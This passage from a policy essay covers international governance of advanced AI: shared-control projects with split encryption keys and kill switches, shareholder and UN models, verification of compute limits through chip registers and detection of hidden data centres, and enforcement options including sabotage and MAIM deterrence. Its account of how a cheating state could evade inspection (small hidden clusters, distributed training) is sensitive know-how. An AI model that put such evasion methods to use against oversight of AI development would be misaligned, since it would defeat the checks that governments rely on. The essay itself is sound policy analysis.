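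A joint project doesn't prevent rival projects either. Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up their own satellite system, Intersputnik, to compete with Intelsat. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, tries to solve this problem by making one consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, under a moratorium on everyone else. Member states would own the consortium jointly and share the benefits fairly. It would concentrate AI development more completely than any of the other plans, so almost everything would depend on how its members voted. The paper leaves aside whether such a moratorium is politically possible.

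### Safeguards inside a central project

Voting rules protect the smaller members only if the United States obeys them. Half of the project's computers would be on American soil, and once they were running AGI, a president could send in troops and ignore the board.

One of the two technical safeguards Forethought proposes is to encrypt the finished model and divide the key among the nine founders, so that unlocking it takes at least six of them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a method for dividing a key this way. To require two keyholders, you hide a secret number at the point where a straight line crosses an axis and give each keyholder one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the number, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but two points fix the line. To require six keyholders, you use a curve that takes six points to fix. The method protects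 a stored model well, but the model must be in usable form to run, and whoever controls the computers might be able to copy it then.

The other safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If each of the nine could shut down the project alone, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be 37%. Bostrom describes a version that avoids this, in which each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and four messages required, six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down.

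Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. The others could then punish an American takeover by destroying their chips, but the United States would still have its own.

A purely national project would have no foreign keyholders, so courts, legislators and independent auditors at home would have to check it. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to such oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A national AGI project should at least have to answer to a committee that includes the opposition, has its own technical staff and can cut off the project's funding.

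### Shares for anyone who can afford them

In Bostrom's model, which needs no new international organisation, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the situation in mid-2025 already resembled this model, since Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, although a few people held controlling stakes in them.

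He relies on property law because it is old and well tested, whereas a new treaty organisation might fail under pressure. Influential people who owned shares would also have a reason to oppose a government takeover. If Chinese investors owned part of the leading American company, China might be a little less desperate to beat it.

Owning shares is different from having control, though. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company had 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the holders of those last 10 would own 1% of the company and cast about 85% of the votes (10,000 of 11,800). Bostrom says his numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But company founders often keep shares with extra votes, so a few people could control a company that millions own. Preventing this would require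 a limit on the votes any one person can cast.

Share ownership most obviously leaves out people with no money to invest. If the girl in Azerbaijan managed to save $100 and bought shares in a company worth $1 trillion, she would own one ten-billionth of it. Someone who invested $1 billion would have ten million times her influence. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but compares it with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who don't live in the United States. Charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor.

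He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96, so shared ownership looks slightly more equal.

Whether share ownership spreads influence more widely than a government project depends on the measure. If every American had an equal say in the project, any group making up 1% of the world's population could hold at most 24% of the influence. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger proportion of its shares. Share ownership therefore includes more countries but gives more power to the very rich. Bostrom could fairly answer that Americans might not have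 an equal say in a secret government project.

His main argument about power is that the company and the host government would each have a kind of veto. A chief executive couldn't release a product that the government had banned, and a government that kept its promises couldn't seize the company. This is better than one decision-maker, but it fails if the president and the chief executive work together. Foreign shareholders would then have little protection, because the United States can already restrict foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds. Data centres abroad or shared kill switches would protect them more.

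Whether the model disperses control also depends on the number of companies, and Bostrom takes no side on how many there should be. Several companies would limit each other's power, though they might race. If a single company were favoured, the government might help it buy its competitors or drive them out of business, and the host country would become the new centre of control.

Shared ownership is the easiest of the three agreements to leave, because shareholders can sell whenever they find a buyer. But selling doesn't protect a country from what the company builds next. Shared ownership also doesn't itself forbid dangerous AI, so the host government or a separate treaty would have to do that.

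Under voting by shares, unlike voting by head, Leo would gain no votes by making a million copies of himself, because the copies would have to divide the shares he already owned. Ana, however, could own shares only if the law let her own property, and most people born in 2080 would have to inherit shares or buy them from someone willing to sell. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence. He expects that after that period people will find it easier to see how humans and digital minds should govern themselves, perhaps with superintelligent advisers. By then, however, today's investors might already own most of what there is to govern.

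A stock-exchange listing could also be bad for digital minds. Bostrom wonders how a company would explain to investors that it had given up billions in profit because there was a 40% chance that its models were conscious.

An older plan would share profits with people who own no shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In its illustration, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A company with profits equal to 5% of world output would give away about 16% of them. With world output at $110 trillion, that would be around $890 billion a year, or a little over $100 per person worldwide.

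A company might make this promise early on because it would probably never have to pay. The promise could be legally binding, but it would give the recipients only money, not a say over the AI. It could complement Bostrom's model, since the girl in Azerbaijan would at least receive something without having to buy a share.

### A UN convention on AGI

All the designs so far give most of the world's governments little or no say. In 2025, a panel of experts led by Jerome Glenn proposed a more inclusive approach, a UN convention on AGI, in *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The convention would sort AI systems by risk, with standards and licences for some, joint research facilities for more dangerous ones, and limits that nobody may cross. It would also aim to share the benefits of AGI fairly.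 It is separate from the convention on AI safeguards that Singapore later proposed.

The panel didn't write a treaty, so there are no voting rules, compute limits, exit terms or provisions for uploaded persons to compare. A framework convention usually sets out general aims and leaves firm limits to later agreements, which each state can refuse. The United States joined the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. It could also join a convention on AGI without accepting any limit on training.

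Giving each state one vote would spread control very widely among governments but less fairly among people, since the 97 least populous UN members could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's population. A few powerful states could instead dominate the convention in practice. Forethought grants that a UN project would be more legitimate than the one it proposes but worries about deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom says that international organisations are often slow and that the countries and companies now in the lead would have little reason to hand over control. Glenn's panel argued that without global management, competition between countries and companies would make AGI more dangerous.

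These objections are strongest against a UN body that tries to build AGI itself. They matter less if the UN has a narrower job, such as deciding when a ban should end. The United States and China could run the ban day to day under something like the MIRI draft, but they would need approval from two-thirds of all states, representing at least half of the world's population, before either could build a superintelligence.

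## Detecting violations

A government that can't tell whether a rival has stopped racing has a reason to keep racing too, even if both have signed an agreement. Verification, which lets the parties check on each other, is supposed to remove that reason.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet check rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. They expect rules about AI weapons to remain much harder to check, partly because armies don't want rivals examining their equipment. So even under a well-verified treaty, other states might not be able to tell whether a head of state was building a robot army loyal to one person.

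### What inspectors would have to check

Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to check where the AI chips are, which data centres house them, what training runs take place, what researchers are working on, and how people use finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from what each party declares and divide the work into four questions:

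- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do anything undeclared?
- Are there large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but find only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden one and have a 70% chance of escaping detection, however strict the checks on declared ones are.

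Most proposals start with hardware because AI chips are physical objects with a fairly narrow purpose. The alternatives are harder to track. A training method fits on a memory stick, and although electricity use is easy to measure, hospitals and smelters also use a lot of it.

Forbidden research is the hardest violation to detect, because a better training method can begin as an idea in one person's head. Testing the idea usually takes compute, so control of chips would catch some of this research. Governments could also track what AI researchers do for a living, but Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that this would raise problems of privacy and national sovereignty.

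The use of finished models matters most for a rule against sole control. If Marta may use her superintelligence only with a joint council's approval, inspectors must know about every copy of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model inside a few closely watched data centres and securing it so that no copy can leave. Even then, inspectors might see what the model did without learning who gave the orders. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to check models, data and code on thousands of chips over several months. These methods don't necessarily reveal who really controls a company, and they could miss a small group consulting a hidden model on a few machines.

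### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory they need. A register could record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards, and inspectors could visit data centres to check it.

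Inspectors could probably detect a large diversion without checking every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sent 100 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only ten chips have been diverted, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling is therefore poor at catching small diversions unless cameras monitor the chips between visits.

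Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. A less intrusive method would be to have chips report their location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But a secret digital key identifies each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away.

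Chips already sold are a bigger problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many could be missing from a register. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden data centres of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch had located held only 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large ones.

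### How small a data centre can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing monitored data centres from breaking the rules, preventing new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which a policy stops working.

They find no clear breaking point for the first two sub-problems. Inspectors who can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing could have it switched off, and governments that can't track new chips could stop the factories. These remedies are drastic, but they don't depend on how much compute a violation takes. The third sub-problem does depend on that, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

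Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips use, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, so 10,000 chips is only a rough lower limit for detection by satellite.

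The table compares Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each data centre would need for two training runs. The first run is the largest the MIRI draft allows, and the second is the largest "Intelsat for AGI" would allow without the project's approval. The times assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without interruption. Real training would take at least twice as long.

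| H100 chips | What an observer might notice | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

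The MIRI limit is therefore much too strict to enforce by satellite. A hundred chips in a container could exceed it within a year, even at half speed. The draft's cut-off for monitoring is 16 H100s, but physical evidence is reliable only for clusters more than 600 times that size. For smaller clusters, the treaty would depend on the chip register and informants. The higher limit would be much easier to enforce but would also allow far more capable AI.

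Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but factories and cryptocurrency miners can draw that much too, and a data centre can generate its own power. These figures also understate the chance of successfully hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Developers can also spread a training run over several places. Scher and Thiergart imagine twenty sites with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one site with 100,000. Each site would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

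### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of checking on large AI projects. Each could in principle answer all four of their questions, so one could expose a violation that the others missed.

| Layer | What it would provide | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of what each chip did | Some features exist, but they probably can't withstand attack by a state |
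| Taps on the cables between chips | Samples of the data that chips exchange | No; they need new hardware and ways to interpret the data |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measurements, such as power use, that reveal undeclared work | No; methods and equipment both need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Yes |
| Interviews | Contradictions or admissions | Yes |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, for states with capable agencies |

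Records made inside the chips would be the most precise, but inspectors would have to trust the machines they were inspecting. Baker and colleagues found that chipmakers often put speed ahead of security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

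Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because governments could jointly design simple devices and attach them to existing chips. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. Harack and colleagues think governments might deploy some outside devices within several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for a more ambitious device, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case. The longer estimate is safer for a treaty to rely on because nobody has tested these systems against a hostile state.

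Companies and armies won't want inspectors to see their models. Harack and colleagues propose a method that works like a sealed envelope:

1. The developer's computers calculate a short code from the model and its training data, and give only the code to the inspectors.
2. The developer later brings the model and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The inspectors check that the model and data produce the same code, which shows that nobody has changed them.
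4. The computers there run the inspectors' tests and release only the results.

The security features this requires already exist on some leading chips, but the neutral data centre doesn't.

Employees could also report violations, which requires none of this technology. A large project has many potential witnesses: OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. A treaty could guarantee employees regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for true reports. However, the number of potential witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the work. In Forethought's coup scenario, hardly anyone is left who could report Dr Reeves.

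The six layers of detection aren't fully independent. A small, loyal team in a country with strict secrecy would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage all at once. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%, but shared weaknesses would make it lower.

Verification also gives power to the people who run it. A worldwide register of chips, with sensors on each one and regular interviews of researchers, would greatly help a government that wanted to dominate AI. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend covering only large-scale AI, limiting what the devices can record, and requiring several parties to approve any measure that can also shut chips down.

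### Making violations a hundred times harder

No system will catch every violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should aim to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, and someone would probably detect it before it finished.

This standard is demanding because Scher and Thiergart expect some governments to be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. If a state could disguise training as permitted work by running its chips at half speed, the training would only take twice as long. Spreading the run over twenty sites might add 30% to the cost. Delays and costs of this size might stop a company but not a major power, although Scher and Thiergart think weaker checks can still help in combination.

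### When the same AI needs less compute

Even if inspectors enforce a compute limit perfectly, better algorithms will gradually let developers do more within it. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, ten times the treaty's limit of 10^24. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, the system will fit under the limit after log 10 ÷ log *g* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall in compute | Fall over three years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
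|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 27-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 216-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 4,096-fold | 1.7 years |

The threefold and sixfold rates are Genewein and colleagues' estimates, and the sixteenfold rate illustrates what might happen if AI automated much of the research.

At the slowest of these rates, anyone could lawfully train the dangerous system in a little over two years, and inspectors would find no violation. Cheating would also get easier, because a run that takes 10,000 chips today would then take about 1,000, which satellites probably wouldn't detect. Efficiency gains could also cancel out the hundredfold obstacle that Scher and Thiergart want. After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a cheat facing that obstacle could train the system as quickly as an unhindered developer can today.

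Governments could keep lowering the limit, but at the threefold rate they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would then have to watch many more small companies and universities, and eventually perhaps people with powerful gaming computers.

These rates may overstate how fast compute needs would fall under a ban. They come from a period when researchers shared many of their ideas and could test them on a growing number of chips. The MIRI draft's ban on efficiency research should also slow progress, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody has yet worked out by how much. The research ban would be among the hardest parts of the treaty to verify.

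Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to study the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is a good reason to have a limit, but a treaty that relies on one should also specify how governments will use the time.

### The biological weapons ban

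The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectors to check compliance. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975 while secretly expanding its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

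Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. AI companies and governments could raise the same objections. Most arms control outside the nuclear field has lacked strong checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major non-nuclear ones, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

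The Soviet case is a reason not to rely too much on whistleblowers. Biopreparat had far more employees than any of the AI projects Baker and colleagues list, and it still kept most of its secrets for about fifteen years. Its staff lived in a police state and had no safe way to contact an inspector, so a formal whistleblower programme might have done better. But some of the countries that would have to join an AI treaty also punish people who reveal state secrets.

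For now, limits on AI should be easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from one small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, whereas AI chips have to be manufactured. This advantage will shrink if the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling.

### Would anyone find a hidden upload?

These studies are about AI systems, so what follows is an inference from their findings and what researchers know about brain emulation. Suppose a company secretly keeps and mistreats a copy of Ana, the uploaded woman.

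At first, her hardware might expose the company. Running her would take thousands of today's chips, perhaps just enough to be detected by satellite, but computers will be smaller and more efficient by the time anyone can make such an emulation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the power needed for a given calculation falls tenfold in about five years and a hundredfold in ten. The company could also use less hardware by running her more slowly.

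Even if inspectors found the computer, it might not show what was happening to Ana. A forbidden training run produces a model, which outsiders may notice if somebody uses it, but cruelty to Ana need not produce anything. The power meter could give the same reading whether she was content or terrified, and restoring an earlier copy would erase her memory of the cruelty.

One of the best ways to check whether a company described an AI training run truthfully is to repeat part of the run. To repeat an hour in the life of an emulation such as Ana, inspectors would have to create another Ana and make her live through it. If the company had tortured Ana during that hour, the inspectors would be torturing the copy. A treaty should forbid this kind of check on emulations.

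The sealed-envelope method could protect a record of when Ana ran, at what speed and from which saved version, without revealing her thoughts. Her host could calculate a code from its log every hour and send it to an independent guardian. If the host later changed the log to hide that it had restored an old copy, the log would no longer match the codes. The guardian would also need to confirm that the original log was true, for example by using sensors on the computer and talking privately with Ana. This would work only if the host had declared her.

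The best opportunity to prevent hidden uploads is at the scanning stage, because scanning a human brain would take so much equipment and data storage that it would be hard to do secretly. A treaty could license the laboratories and require them to register every scan. Copying the finished emulation would be much easier. Ana would fit on fewer than a hundred large hard drives, since she would take up about 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of memory per neuron. Laboratories would therefore have to guard emulations as carefully as AI companies guard their best models, because inspectors would have little chance of finding a stolen copy.

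## Enforcing the agreement without creating a new sole controller

Inspectors who find a secret training run can report it, but someone else has to stop it. Anyone powerful enough to stop every government and company in the world could also take over from them. An agreement against sole control therefore has to stop violators and restrain whoever enforces it.

### When punishment deters a violation

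A penalty deters a violation if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a government could gain $100 billion from an illegal training run. Others have a 60% chance of detecting it, and would then impose a penalty of $200 billion in lost trade. The expected penalty is 0.6 × $200 billion, or $120 billion, so the government does better to comply.

Now suppose the run would produce a superintelligence that no other country could resist, and the government values this at $100 trillion, about a year of world output. If the harshest possible sanctions would cost it $50 trillion, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. It might also avoid that loss by using the superintelligence to make other countries lift the sanctions. Detection would therefore help only if it came early enough for other countries to act before the run finished.

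If the others stop the run in time, the violator pays the penalty and gains nothing. Let *q* be the chance that they stop it, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. The threat deters a violation if *q* × *F* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*. If the gain is worth $100 trillion, *q* must be above two-thirds with a $50 trillion penalty and above 91% with a $10 trillion penalty. No government puts a dollar value on dominating the world, and one that feared losing control of the AI would value success much less. But when the prize is this large, being able to stop the run matters more than the size of the punishment.

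### Acting before breakout

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to go from starting a breach to an advantage others can no longer undo. Enforcement works only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose Marta's government has joined the treaty but secretly lets her train a forbidden system. Training takes 240 days, and she needs another 60 to turn the system into a decisive advantage, so her breakout time is 300 days. Inspectors notice after 120 days, the treaty's council takes 30 days to decide what to do, and its members need 20 more to disable her data centre by hacking its power supply, so they stop her on day 170.

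A year later, better algorithms have cut the training time to 80 days and the breakout time to 140 days. The same response would come 30 days too late. Even if the council decided in one day, the response would take 141 days, so inspectors would have to find the violation sooner.

### Five responses, from mildest to most severe

The table applies five possible responses to this hypothetical case. Each total includes the 150 days for detection and decision.

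| Response | Days to stop the training | Total | Soon enough at first (300 days)? | A year later (140 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Might never stop it | – | No | No |
| Chip embargo | More than 1,000 | More than 1,150 | No | No |
| Sanctions | 730 | 880 | No | No |
| Sabotage | 20 | 170 | Yes | No |
| Air strike | 2 | 152 | Yes | No |

The mildest response to a violation is to withdraw the benefits of membership. The MIRI draft treaty proposes that members share computing clusters for approved uses and help poorer countries with costs. A small country that relied on those clusters would have much more to lose than the United States or China, which have plenty of chips of their own.

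A chip embargo would do more damage because so few companies can make advanced chips. The team notes that chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an excluded country's stock would shrink. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would be left after three years. An embargo can therefore prevent a country's next violation but is too slow to stop Marta.

Sanctions such as freezing assets abroad or banning trade affect the whole economy. They can make a government negotiate, but its leaders may let the population suffer while they finish the project. The MIRI team would also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries and make researchers liable to arrest if they move abroad to do forbidden work.

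Sabotage can work within weeks, but it mainly delays a project. Hackers might corrupt Marta's training data or switch off the cooling, but she could restart the training run. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

An air strike is faster still, but it requires knowing where the data centre is, and it could start a war or kill uploaded persons. If Ana's emulation were running in the same building, cutting the power would stop her, and a bomb might destroy her only copy. A government could put uploads in its military data centres to discourage attacks. The laws of war already require armies to try to keep military targets away from civilians, and an AI treaty could similarly require hosts to keep uploaded persons in separate, declared buildings.

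### What the UN Charter allows

States can usually withdraw benefits, stop exporting chips and impose sanctions without UN permission, although trade agreements may limit them. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. An air strike on a data centre would normally break this rule, and so would a cyberattack that caused similar physical destruction. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that only slowed a training run would break it.

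Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI system isn't an attack, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the system will be dangerous. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

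Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can declare a threat to peace, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and authorise force. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the decision. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, can therefore each block action against themselves.

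An AI treaty can't simply create a wider right to use force than the UN Charter allows, because Article 103 of the Charter puts a state's Charter duties above its duties under other treaties. Parties might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their own data centres, but a government that withdrew its consent could dispute this, and countries that never joined the treaty would not have consented at all.

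### How the MIRI draft treats violators and non-members

If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include hacking an AI project, seizing its chips and destroying them by military force. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take such action without waiting for the Council.

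The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a party must try milder measures first. The party must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it can't use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action.

The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims that self-defence may require action before an attack, which goes well beyond the usual reading of that article. It also treats any unauthorised training run above the treaty's limits as aimed at superintelligence. A university that carelessly exceeded those limits with a hundred chips could therefore give foreign governments grounds to act. Proportionality should rule out bombing the university, but the government that wants to act is the first to judge what is proportionate.

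Non-members and countries that have left face the same threat of Protective Actions. The draft also denies non-members access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country can reasonably object to rules written and enforced by two governments in which it has no vote, though it can't reasonably claim that building superintelligence is a private matter if superintelligence could kill everyone.

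The two Council members are harder to restrain. The United States could use its veto to block an inspection of an American data centre and any finding that the country had broken the treaty. China could still use its own spies and take Protective Actions by itself. So to restrain its strongest members, the treaty ultimately relies on the threat that they will attack each other's data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

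*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat can work without a treaty. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. The United States wouldn't try to build an AI that could dominate China, or that might escape control, because it would know that China would sabotage the project.

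"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a government could escalate against a rival's AI project. It first spies on the project, then secretly disrupts it, perhaps with an insider's help. If that fails, it openly launches cyberattacks on the project's power or cooling, then considers missile strikes, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps hide the early steps.

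Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM is already the default because data centres are vulnerable. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They expect a treaty to fail if it isn't backed by the threat of force.

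MAIM's advantage for shared control is that it needs no central enforcer, but it gives a say only to countries that can carry out sabotage. Azerbaijan would have to hope that the United States, China or another power objected to the same projects it did.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like MAIM may be the default, but notes that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Neither condition is guaranteed, particularly if a project can run on 10,000 chips and stay hidden. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that it could cause military escalation. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, governments could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

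The nuclear analogy is also weaker than it looks. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows it has been hit, but under MAIM a government has to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will produce. Suppose two governments each examine ten harmless projects a year, with an independent 2% chance of mistaking each project for a dangerous one. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

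AI could also leave less time to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing AI research might make ten years of progress in one. If breakout time shrank in proportion, Marta's 300 days would become 30. MAIM therefore looks more useful as a backup to a treaty than as a substitute for one, because treaty inspectors could give each side better information before it acted.

### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

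North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported the country to the Security Council that February. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October of that year, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

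Other governments had known about the problem for years but failed to decide and act. Bombing the nuclear sites was risky because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response, and China didn't want its neighbour to collapse. Once North Korea had nuclear weapons, attacking it became even more dangerous. It tested five more by 2017 despite increasingly severe sanctions.

The MIRI team calls North Korea a good example of how countries can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology, but it better illustrates how sanctions can punish a government without stopping it. The same failure with AI could be worse, because the world might not survive a hostile superintelligence as it has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea.

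### Iran and the sanctions that returned without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism, called snapback, designed to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution imposing new sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant that reported a serious breach would instead start a 30-day countdown. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto.

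Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025. The Council failed to agree on continued relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China argued that the move was invalid, partly because the United States had left the deal in 2018. Iran argued in a December 2026 letter, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, that the underlying resolution expired in October 2025 and no longer has legal effect.

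Snapback restored the sanctions, but it couldn't make the Council enforce them. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor compliance, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). According to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026), Russia and China rejected eight candidates, and the sanctions committee had no chair and couldn't work. In September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia had ended UN expert monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in the same way in 2024.

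An AI treaty could copy snapback and avoid this weakness. A country's permission to import chips could lapse every 90 days unless inspectors certified that it was complying. The inspectors' budget and appointments would also have to continue automatically, so nobody could stop enforcement by refusing to fill a post.

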